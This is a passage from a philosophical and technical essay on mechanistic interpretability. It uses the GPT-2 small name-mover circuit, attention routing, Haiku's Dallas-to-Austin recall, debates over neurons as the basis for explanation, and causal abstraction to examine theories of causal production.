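S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name, and −1 if the signal identifies "Mary" as the repeated name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

### Heads that suppress and heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over and the two negative heads suppressed "Mary" less. One negative head even began to promote it. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so that it learns to work without them.

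*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains why the negative heads changed. These heads normally attend to "Mary" and suppress it because the name movers have already written "Mary" to the last position. When the researchers replaced the name movers' output to the negative heads with activations from sentences with unrelated names, the extra attention to "Mary" nearly disappeared. The attention weight on "Mary" exceeded the weight on the first "John" by only 0.08 in one head and 0.0006 in the other.

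Disabling the name movers therefore produces both patterns that Hall used to separate production from dependence. The backup heads resemble the second rock, which would have broken the glass if the first had missed. The negative heads resemble the enemy fighter, because stopping them increases the lead of "Mary". If we measured only the final lead, the name movers would seem hardly to matter, although they do most of the copying in the normal run.

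### Later tests of the circuit

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's lead, and this percentage is the circuit's faithfulness score. But the circuit was incomplete, because they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect it and the full model differently, and found some that left the two up to 3.09 points apart.

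The score also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) removed individual connections between heads instead of whole heads. This is arguably a fairer test, since Wang and colleagues had specified which connections they thought mattered, but it gave a median score well over 100 per cent. Scores also varied greatly between sentences. Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of removal partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Replacing outputs with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that some name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Replacing outputs with zeros also removes that information.

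Another problem appears when both names occur twice. If the circuit worked by removing repeated names and giving the one that remained, it should fail on such sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that it does better than the full model, with a lead of 2.72 points against the full model's 2.12. The three-step description of the algorithm is therefore too simple, though this doesn't mean that the steering heads are unimportant.

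The most informative later test, reported in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), checked whether the circuit gives the same answers as GPT-2 small, including the wrong ones. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. For the model's other errors, the circuit gave the correct name. Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 of the omitted outputs, each from a particular head at a particular position. On new sentences, this expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the model's errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

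The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and most of them were failures of routing. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the steering heads' altered signal into the queries of the name movers and their negative and backup counterparts, without changing the keys or values, the original circuit gave the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases. In most cases, the copying heads could therefore produce the wrong name without any change in the vectors available for them to copy. The object in the sentence partly explained the altered signal. Replacing the information from words such as "bone" with that from "snack" corrected 107 of the errors.

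### What frozen attention leaves out

Copying is easier to trace than routing. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a sum of transformed vectors, one from each position, and researchers can follow the term that came from "Mary" to the final score. A steering head affects the attention weights, so its most important effect does not appear as a term in this sum.

Suppose that a name mover's scaled scores are 3 for "Mary" and 3 for the first "John", and that the other words don't matter. Softmax gives each name a weight of 0.5. A steering head now adds a vector to the last position, which changes the name mover's query so that the score for "John" falls to 0 and the score for "Mary" stays at 3. The weight on "Mary" is then

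e³ / (e³ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 21.1 ≈ 0.95

The name mover now copies "Mary" almost twice as strongly, although neither the vector at "Mary" nor its match with the query has changed. If a researcher fixes the attention weights at 0.95 and 0.05 and then deletes the steering head's vector, the name mover copies "Mary" just as strongly, so the steering head seems to have no effect.

Many methods hold attention fixed in this way. Anthropic's attribution graphs, for example, show how features in a model influence one another, and treat attention patterns as constants so that these influences are linear and add up. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong connection from the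 first "Sally" to the answer, which showed that the model had attended to "Sally" but not why. Kamath and colleagues write that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

Their method explains the scores that softmax converts into weights. They describe the residual stream at each position approximately as a sum of features. If the features at the current position are vectors u_m with strengths a_m, and those at an earlier position are v_n with strengths b_n, the score before scaling is

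(W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) ≈ Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (W_Q u_m) · (W_K v_n)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, one in the query and one in the key. The full calculation also includes terms for a constant and for whatever the features fail to capture. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, to identify the heads whose scores need explaining.

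In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads selected for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys of these heads but left it in the vectors that the heads copy. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally", because the heads no longer attended to the information they needed, even though it was still there to copy.

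Another case shows that the choice of route can determine an answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour in the question matches the fruit's, and another set attends to it when the colours differ. Both sets read much of the same information, but the first writes a feature for plausible properties and the second writes a feature for discordant statements. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries alone switched the attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

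Two other papers address the same gap. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies the features that some components write and that attention heads later use to compute where to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts.

The method of Kamath and colleagues works less well for heads like the steering heads in GPT-2 small. It explains the score at each position, but a position's attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. In the numerical example above, a negative term at "John" raises the attention to "Mary". The method calculates such terms, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand.

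### Causation as the transfer of information

Researchers often say that a circuit like this one "moves" information between words. Some philosophers think that all production consists of moving information. If they are right, a steering head might produce "Mary" even though it contributes no term to the score.

Illari (2011), in *Why Theories of Causality Need Production*, argues that scientists need a notion of production to decide which causal claims are possible. Biochemists reject a proposed reaction if it needs more energy than is available, and physicists reject any cause whose influence would have to travel faster than light. The idea of difference-making doesn't explain these constraints, because it leaves open what links a cause to its effect. Transformers have similar constraints. For example, a head in layer 9 can't affect one in layer 7 on the same forward pass, however closely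 their activity is correlated.

Illari also separates the question of what production is from the question of what causation is in general. She leaves it to theories of difference-making to explain which properties of a cause are relevant to its effect and how this depends on context. A theory of production still has to apply across the sciences, which theories based on energy or momentum don't do, and make sense of absences, as when someone is late because a bus didn't come.

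For a solution, she turns to John Collier's 1999 proposal that a cause passes information on to its effect. The effect must receive the same individual instance, or "token", of the information, not just a matching one. Collier measures the information in a thing by the yes-or-no questions needed to classify it uniquely. The answers form a string of ones and zeros, and the information is what remains after compressing the string as far as possible. Nobody has to ask the questions, so rocks and engines contain information too. For physical systems, Collier adds a principle that links information to entropy. He also distinguishes the free energy that drives a process from the structure that guides it. In a steam engine, the free energy comes from the difference in temperature and pressure between the generator and the condenser, while the engine's design provides the structure.

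In the 1999 version, a process is causal if a particular part of its information is the same at the start and the end. In 2010 Collier added a theory of channels. As Illari explains it, two systems are linked if knowing the state of the first always tells you at least part of the state of the second. A torch contains a series of such links, from the switch through the battery and case to the bulb. A causal connection exists if a channel preserves part of the information in the first state.

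Illari adds that these channels are mechanisms. On her view, binding, breaking and pushing are different ways of transmitting information, and each science discovers which ways exist in its field and what limits them. Her account can therefore include the knowledge of particular activities that Machamer and colleagues found missing from Salmon's theory, while still holding that all activities have something in common. Illari and Federica Russo later applied this account to biomarkers, the measurable traces that link exposure to a pollutant with a later disease. Epidemiologists follow these traces through the body without claiming to track energy or momentum, and Illari and Russo argue that an informational account describes this work better than older theories of production.

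Bogen and Machamer (2010), in *Mechanistic Information and Causal Continuity*, give information a more limited role. They think causes and correlations alone can't fully explain how some biological processes, such as the expression of DNA and a reflex in the leech, continue from step to step. They introduce "mechanistic information" to explain this continuity, and distinguish it from Shannon's statistical measure and from Francis Crick's idea of genetic information. But they think other processes involve no information, including the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions by which cells obtain energy. If they are right, some productive mechanisms don't transmit information, and Illari's account can't cover production in general. Illari replies that their notion captures only one kind of information.

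Illari's account fits transformers better than theories based on conserved quantities do, since it makes sense to ask how much information one vector carries about another and whether a head preserves it. Her account is therefore applicable, in her sense, but it is less successful at separating production from correlation. Suppose two identical computers run GPT-2 small on the same sentence. We can infer the state of either computer from the other, yet neither affects the other. Collier can answer that the computers hold two separate tokens of the same information, whereas causation requires a single token to persist. But when a name mover copies "Mary", the original stays where it was, so the information again exists in two places. To say that the second instance came from the first, and did not arise separately, we need to know that the first produced it. In a transformer, we know this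 from the equations, not from the amount of information.

### Absences and disconnection

The problem of absences seems worse for steering heads, because they work by blocking. Schaffer argues in *Causation by Disconnection* that some causes have no physical connection to their effects. In an example that Illari quotes from a later paper of his, pulling a trigger removes a catch called the sear from the path of a spring, which then uncoils and fires the gun. The finger removes an obstacle but supplies none of the force that drives the bullet. Such cases are also common in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists omission and double prevention among the difficulties for theories based on conserved quantities. Dowe calls such cases "quasi-causation", but Illari considers them too common in science to set aside.

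She solves this by reconsidering what counts as a gap. If Billy tells Suzy that he will meet her for lunch unless he phones by noon, and he hasn't phoned by then, she knows to go. Suzy gets the information even though nothing travels from Billy to her. Likewise, a string of ones and zeros can consist of pulses and missing pulses. A gap in space and time is therefore not always a gap in the transmission of information.

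This works well for computers. In a simple inverter made of one transistor and a resistor, a low input switches the transistor off, which disconnects the output from ground and lets the power supply raise the output voltage. The low input causes the high output much as the trigger fires the gun. A theory of production that excluded disconnection would exclude some of the most basic operations of digital machines. Illari's theory can instead treat the low voltage as a zero that the circuit turns into a one.

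It also works for the steering head in the numerical example. When "John" does not receive attention, the name mover still computes a score of 0 for it, adds e⁰ to the denominator instead of e³, and divides by the total. Every step takes a number from the previous step, so an unbroken series of operations connects the steering head to the output. Hall's escort pilot had no such connection. Fazekas and Kampis argue in *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive* that philosophers have been too quick to reject physical connections because of negative causes. Transformers are an easy case for their argument, at least at the level of the equations, because every absence in a transformer is also the presence of some value.

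When the name movers are missing, the vector at the last position has only a small component for "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less. The small value matters only because training gave these heads weights that make them respond differently to a large one, just as Billy's silence matters only because of what he told Suzy.

Illari's claim about absences therefore holds in this case. Blocking leaves no gap in the chain from a steering head to the final scores. But even with an unbroken chain, the information that arrives may differ from the information the steering head sent.

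### A gate that carries no information

A simplified case of routing with three bits shows why. A gate g selects one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The output y copies x₁ if g is 0 and x₂ if g is 1. The bits g, x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| x₁ | x₂ | y if g = 0 | y if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

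Shannon's measure of information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who knows nothing about y is uncertain by 1 bit, as with a fair coin. Learning g doesn't help, because each column for y contains two zeros and two ones. The gate alone therefore carries 0 bits about the output:

I(g; y) = 1 − 1 = 0

Now suppose that she already knows x₁ and x₂. If they are equal, which happens half the time, she knows y without looking at the gate. If they differ, y could be either, and learning g settles it. Given the inputs, the gate therefore carries half a bit on average:

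I(g; y | x₁, x₂) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

The inputs together carry the other half bit. Changing g changes the output in half of all cases, yet the output alone carries no information about the gate's setting. If causation were always the transfer of a particular token of information from cause to effect, we could not identify the token transferred here.

The circuit in GPT-2 small has the same structure. Wang and colleagues drew names at random from a list of 100. If the model always answers correctly, and the position signal carries only whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then that signal by itself carries no information about which name is the answer. The token signal rules out one name in 100, so it carries log₂(100/99), or about 0.015 bits. But once we know which two names are in the sentence, either signal carries a full bit, since the two names are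 always different. The position signal also has more than twice the effect of the token signal, although it carries less information about the answer on its own. The amount of information a signal carries by itself is therefore a poor guide to what the signal does.

One could defend the transmission account by counting information only relative to a background. The gate then carries half a bit relative to x₁ and x₂. If the inputs are permanently fixed at 0 and 1, y always equals g, and the gate carries a full bit even without further knowledge. Collier's torch is like this, because its battery hardly changes. The heads that check the colour of a banana are roughly like this too, since each set writes much the same thing whenever it attends. In these cases routing is transmission, because the choice of route is what gets transmitted. But the amount a gate transmits then depends on what else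 varies, so it is not a quantity that the gate has and passes on.

Illari has a better defence. She leaves context to theories of difference-making, so she can say that the gate's influence on y depends on context and that her theory only has to explain the links. The circuit has two links. The steering heads send the name movers a signal about the position and identity of "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the last position. Both links transmit information, but the information is different, and none about "Mary" has to pass through the steering heads.

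The gate also shows why both links matter. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and g selects x₂. The 1 in the output comes from x₂, but changing only g or only x₁ would not change the output. Here the gate determines which input produces the output without affecting the output's value, so researchers can't identify the source by measuring the output alone and have to examine the route.

Steering is therefore a productive activity, and its product is an attention pattern. It meets Glennan's standard because we can say how it works at a lower level. The steering head's vector changes a query, the query changes the scores, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues support this account, because changing only queries or only keys redirected the copying. The steering heads are also a cause of the answer "Mary", since they determine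 what the name movers copy, but describing them as moving "Mary" to the end of the sentence is misleading.

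## A two-step recall and the writing of features

An attention head can copy "Mary" because the name is in the sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", although neither "Austin" nor "Texas" appears in the prompt. To do this, the model has to write a feature for something the prompt only implies. This is harder to assess than copying, because the prompt contains no original to compare the feature with.

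### From Dallas to Austin

A model completing the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it could have learned during training that "Austin" tends to follow sentences like this one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Haiku does both.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer through a substitute for part of the model. Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers. It has 30 million features, which are artificial neurons that stay inactive on most text. Researchers label each feature by looking at passages that activate it. The team replaced the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, kept the attention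 patterns that Haiku had computed for the prompt, and calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then grouped features with related labels by hand.

In the resulting attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which favours naming a capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin", which raises the score of "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", bypassing "Texas".

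The substitute only approximates Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues add error terms, which are corrections they calculate for each prompt and cannot interpret. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives Haiku's answer on that prompt, so the agreement is not evidence that the features correspond to anything in Haiku. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models into interpretable components towards research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

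### Swapping one state for another

The evidence about Haiku itself comes from interventions on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and "Texas" hardly changed. When they inhibited "say a capital" itself, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

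The researchers also ran Haiku on the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features were active in place of the "Texas" ones. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain this, since "Dallas" was still in the prompt. Similar swaps worked with other places, but some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

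Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. The method holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer always match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's answers. To inhibit a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which does more than remove it.

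Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using a substitute model. They identified 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer, chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups that match the categories found in Haiku. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of the other groups, except the "state" group, also changed the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

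The match between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues selected the 23 neurons by hand and already knew the categories. The effects on the answers are stronger evidence, although the researchers also chose how strongly to adjust each group. Their trace is better evidence of production than the Haiku trace, since every term in it belongs to the model rather than to a substitute. But like the attribution graphs, their method holds attention fixed, so it leaves out routing.

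### Adding, persisting and reading

The way a neuron writes is simple. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If the activation is a and the vector is w, then

h ← h + a w

In Llama, the activation is the product of two numbers that the neuron calculates from the stream, and it can be negative, so one neuron can add either a multiple of w or a multiple of −w. Later layers only make further additions, so a w remains a term in the sum at that position. A later neuron reads the stream by taking its dot product with a vector r, which gives

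r · (h + a w) = r · h + a (r · w)

The second term is what the neuron picks up from the write, and it is zero if r and w are perpendicular.

Trouble starts when two features have directions that are close but not perpendicular. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, "Texas" has the direction u = (1, 0), and "oil" has the direction v = (0.2, 0.98). Both vectors have a length of about 1, and their cosine is 0.2. A component writes "Texas" with a strength of 5, and no component writes "oil". A neuron that reads along u gets 5, and a neuron that reads along v gets

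v · 5u = 5 × 0.2 = 1

The "oil" neuron therefore receives a small signal even though no component wrote "oil". If the neuron activates only above 2, the signal has no effect. But in a larger space, three features might each have a cosine of 0.2 with "oil". If components write all three, each with a strength of 5, the neuron receives 3 and activates by mistake.

Training can reduce this interference by giving a neuron a reading vector that differs from the writing vector. In the example, r = (0, 1.02) picks up nothing from "Texas" and the full strength of "oil". This can't work for every feature at once if there are more features than dimensions, but most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.04, so a write of strength 5 along one reads as about 0.2 along the other.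 A hundred such writes with random signs would typically add up to about 2, which is enough to matter.

Interference also affects experiments. Changing "Texas" from 5 to −5 changes the reading along "oil" from 1 to −1, so the researcher has altered both features. When an inhibition experiment only stops the model from giving the right answer, such side effects might be the cause. They are less likely to explain the result of the swap, because accidental interference would probably not produce the capital of the specific state the researchers had chosen.

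A vector can stay in the stream while its effect changes, if later layers read it differently. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which helps explain how a component can use a vector written many layers earlier.

### Whether a write is only part of a sum

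A sceptic might say that a feature write is just a name for part of a sum. The vector (5.2, 0.98) is 5 units of "Texas" plus 1 unit of "oil", but it is also 5.29 units of a single feature, "Texas oil", whose direction lies between the two. The vector alone doesn't determine which description is right. The same problem arises in Haiku, where one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Another transcoder might have divided it into a feature for Texas and a feature for law.

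This objection is strong if we have only the finished vector. But suppose one neuron adds (5, 0) in layer 5 and another adds (0.2, 0.98) in layer 7. These are two additions, whatever we call their directions, and a neuron in layer 6 can respond to the first without the second. In Llama, the model's weights and activations determine what each neuron adds. In Haiku, the transcoder determines how researchers divide the additions into features, so the objection is stronger there. The swap shows that adding the "California" vectors has the predicted effect, but not that Haiku has a separate part that adds them.

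Writes that cancel earlier ones show that a write is a change in the stream's state, not just the state that results. If a neuron in layer 5 writes 5 units of "Texas" and a neuron in layer 20 writes −5, the stream after layer 20 contains no more of "Texas" than if neither neuron had been active. But a "say Austin" neuron in layer 12 has already read the 5 units and raised the score of "Austin". Two runs can therefore end with the same amount of "Texas" in the stream and still give different answers because of what happened in earlier layers.

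Haiku seems to have counterparts of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Lindsey and colleagues often found features that activate just before a particular token and lower its score, including one that lowers the score of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely answer. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure.

The difference between cancelling a write and never making it could matter in practice, because both might leave the model with the same answer. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers would miss this hidden knowledge, whether or not the hiding works by cancellation.

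### Additions that nothing reads

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that became a famous example of how networks might store many features in few neurons. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and Cammarata and Olah assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) called this a misreading, because nothing in the network reads the combination. InceptionV1 isn't a transformer, but researchers could make the same mistake with a residual stream, because they may be able to detect a feature in a vector even though no later component uses it.

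An addition that no component reads still has effects. Most transformers rescale the stream before a component reads it, so that its size stays about the same. If the stream has a length of 10 and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the new length is about 11.2, and rescaling shrinks everything already there by about 11 per cent. This shrinking is probably not the addition's function, just as making a noise is not the function of the heart.

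Such cases can be classified in the same way as the neurons in the first example of a mechanism. A neuron that releases neurotransmitter where there are no receptors has still released it, but it hasn't transmitted a signal. Likewise, adding a vector is an activity whether or not a later component reads the result. It counts as an activity because, like copying, it happens at a definite stage and in a definite amount, and it changes the stream. The addition is a feature write only if later components respond to it as a feature. The same addition could therefore be a write in one model and a useless by-product in another with different weights in its later layers.

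Whether a component writes a feature therefore depends partly on what happens downstream. Researchers can check whether later components respond, so this isn't a matter of interpretation. In preliminary work for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

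Researchers often amplify a feature to show that later components use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." This shows that later components respond to the feature when it is extremely strong. Testing whether they respond the same way at its ordinary strength requires a less extreme intervention, such as removing the feature while the model processes a text about the bridge.

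### The return to neurons

If writing is an activity, there should be a vehicle that gets written. The most concrete candidate is a neuron's activation, which appears in the model's equations.

Neurons also have an advantage over the individual numbers in the residual stream. In principle, engineers could rotate the stream, as they rotated weights for the analog arrays, without changing the model's outputs, so no individual number in it is special. They couldn't rotate the neurons without changing the outputs, because the function f acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues found that they needed circuits about a hundred times smaller when they described feed-forward layers by their neurons than when they described them by the numbers the layers add to the stream. About 200 neurons accounted almost completely for how the Llama 3.1 8B base model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

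For years, many researchers thought neurons were hopeless as units of explanation because one neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. This property is called polysemanticity. But a neuron may sometimes seem polysemantic because researchers lack the concept that connects the things it responds to. A commenter under the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines people who find a neuron that activates more when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. They conclude that it must be polysemantic, but it may be tracking entropy.

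Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the case against neurons had been overstated. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures of jobs by the way neurons develop in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages are preliminary, and Cammarata accepts that they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

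Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds rather than what activates it, which is more relevant to the question of writing. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

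Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examine both what drives each neuron and what later components do with its output. They also found that silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step in one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied with measurements of 23 models. When the rise in error was limited to the same 2.9 per cent, the share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the whole could still be too large for anyone to follow even if each neuron had a clear job.

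### Neurons, directions and regions

Even if most neurons have a single function, a single neuron may not be the vehicle for what we want to explain. In Llama's "Dallas" group, one of the two neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Neither is specific to Dallas, so the model must use a combination of neurons to distinguish it. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a similar pattern for the days of the week, which share a core set of neurons and differ in a few others that promote or suppress particular days.

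The architecture provides another reason not to choose neurons. A neuron's activation exists only inside its own feed-forward layer. Later layers receive only the stream, where the neuron's contribution has merged with all the others. If five neurons each write 1 unit along the "Texas" direction, a later neuron that reads along this direction gets 5, just as it would if a single neuron had written 5. The vehicles can therefore be neuron activations inside a feed-forward layer and values along directions in the stream between layers, so research on neurons and research on directions can address different parts of the explanation.

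Identifying the vehicle with a direction may still be too simple. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that the vehicles in some neural networks are clusters in the space of possible activations. A network that has learned to classify inputs maps similar inputs to the same region and then processes everything in that region the same way, which explains how it can classify inputs it was not trained on. On this view, the vehicle for "Texas" would be a set of states of the stream that later components process in the same way, and the exact distance along a direction would not matter within that set.

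Some results suggest that directions are not enough. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, one method finds that a vision model represents a rabbit in a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A value along a single direction can't represent that arrangement. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger interventions for some places outside the United States. They suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the circuit, but another possible explanation is that the stream has to reach a certain region before later components respond.

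The two views make different predictions about gradual changes. Suppose researchers increase "Texas" in small steps and record the activation of "say Austin". If it rises in proportion, the value along the direction is the better candidate for the vehicle. If it stays low, jumps and then levels off, later components respond alike to a whole region. Measuring the probability of the answer instead would be misleading, because softmax can turn a steady rise in the score of "Austin" into a sudden jump in its probability. Arora and colleagues varied their "say a capital" neuron in steps from zero to twice its normal activation, but they plotted probabilities, so their results don't distinguish a direction from a region.

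## A same-or-different task and the search for vehicles

Directions and regions are both parts of activation space. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a vehicle need not be either, and their main example is a task simple enough to work through by hand. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, two identical squares and two identical smiling faces call for "yes", and so do a square with a circle and a smile with a frown.

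The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983. Chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Some researchers concluded that the task requires symbols, and that a neural network could not learn it in a way that carries over to new objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that ordinary trained networks can learn it this way. They then ask whether such a network judges each pair separately and compares the two judgments, as psychologists might expect.

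### Three gates and thirteen numbers

The expected method is a circuit of three identical gates. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Suppose each object is either 0 or 1. The first gate compares objects A₁ and A₂ and outputs B₁, the second compares A₃ and A₄ and outputs B₂, and the third compares B₁ and B₂ and outputs the answer, C.

This circuit is a causal model, meaning a set of variables, each with a function that calculates its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one or more of these functions, most simply with a constant. For example, if we set B₂ to 1, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect it, and the third gate compares B₁ with 1.

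Geiger and colleagues compare the circuit with a hand-made network of thirteen variables, which is also a causal model. The first four are the inputs, x₁ to x₄. As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first layer is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

so h₁ + h₂ is the distance between the first two inputs, and h₃ + h₄ is the distance between the last two. The second layer compares these distances and also passes them on:

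k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99 k₃ − 0.99 k₄)

and the answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is greater. Geiger and colleagues print the last two weights as +0.99, but this must be a misprint, because y would then be 1.98 when both pairs differ and the network would wrongly answer "no". *Causal Abstraction* (2023), an earlier technical paper by Geiger, Icard and others, describes the larger network that they simplified, and there both terms have a minus sign. With that correction, two inputs give these results:

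| | Inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 | Inputs 1, 1 and 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second layer | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | −1.98 | 0.01 |
| Output y | 0 | 0.01 |
| Answer | yes | no |

The circuit gives the same answers as the network, but so would any other method that solves the task. We can test whether the network uses this circuit by patching the network. Let B₁ correspond to the pair h₁ and h₂, with the value 1 if they are equal, and let B₂ correspond to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. We run the network on the first input in the table, but take h₃ and h₄ from a run in which the last two objects match, so both are 0. The first layer is now 1, 0, 0, 0, the second is 1, 0, 1, 0, and y is 0.01, so the network answers "no". The circuit predicts this answer, because B₁ is 0 and we have set B₂ to 1.

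If every such test succeeds, the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network. In general, researchers assign each variable of the simpler model its own group of variables in the detailed one, and may leave some out, as the second layer is here. They also need a map τ from detailed states to simple ones, and a map ω from interventions on the detailed model L to interventions on the simple model H. Abstraction requires that

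τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

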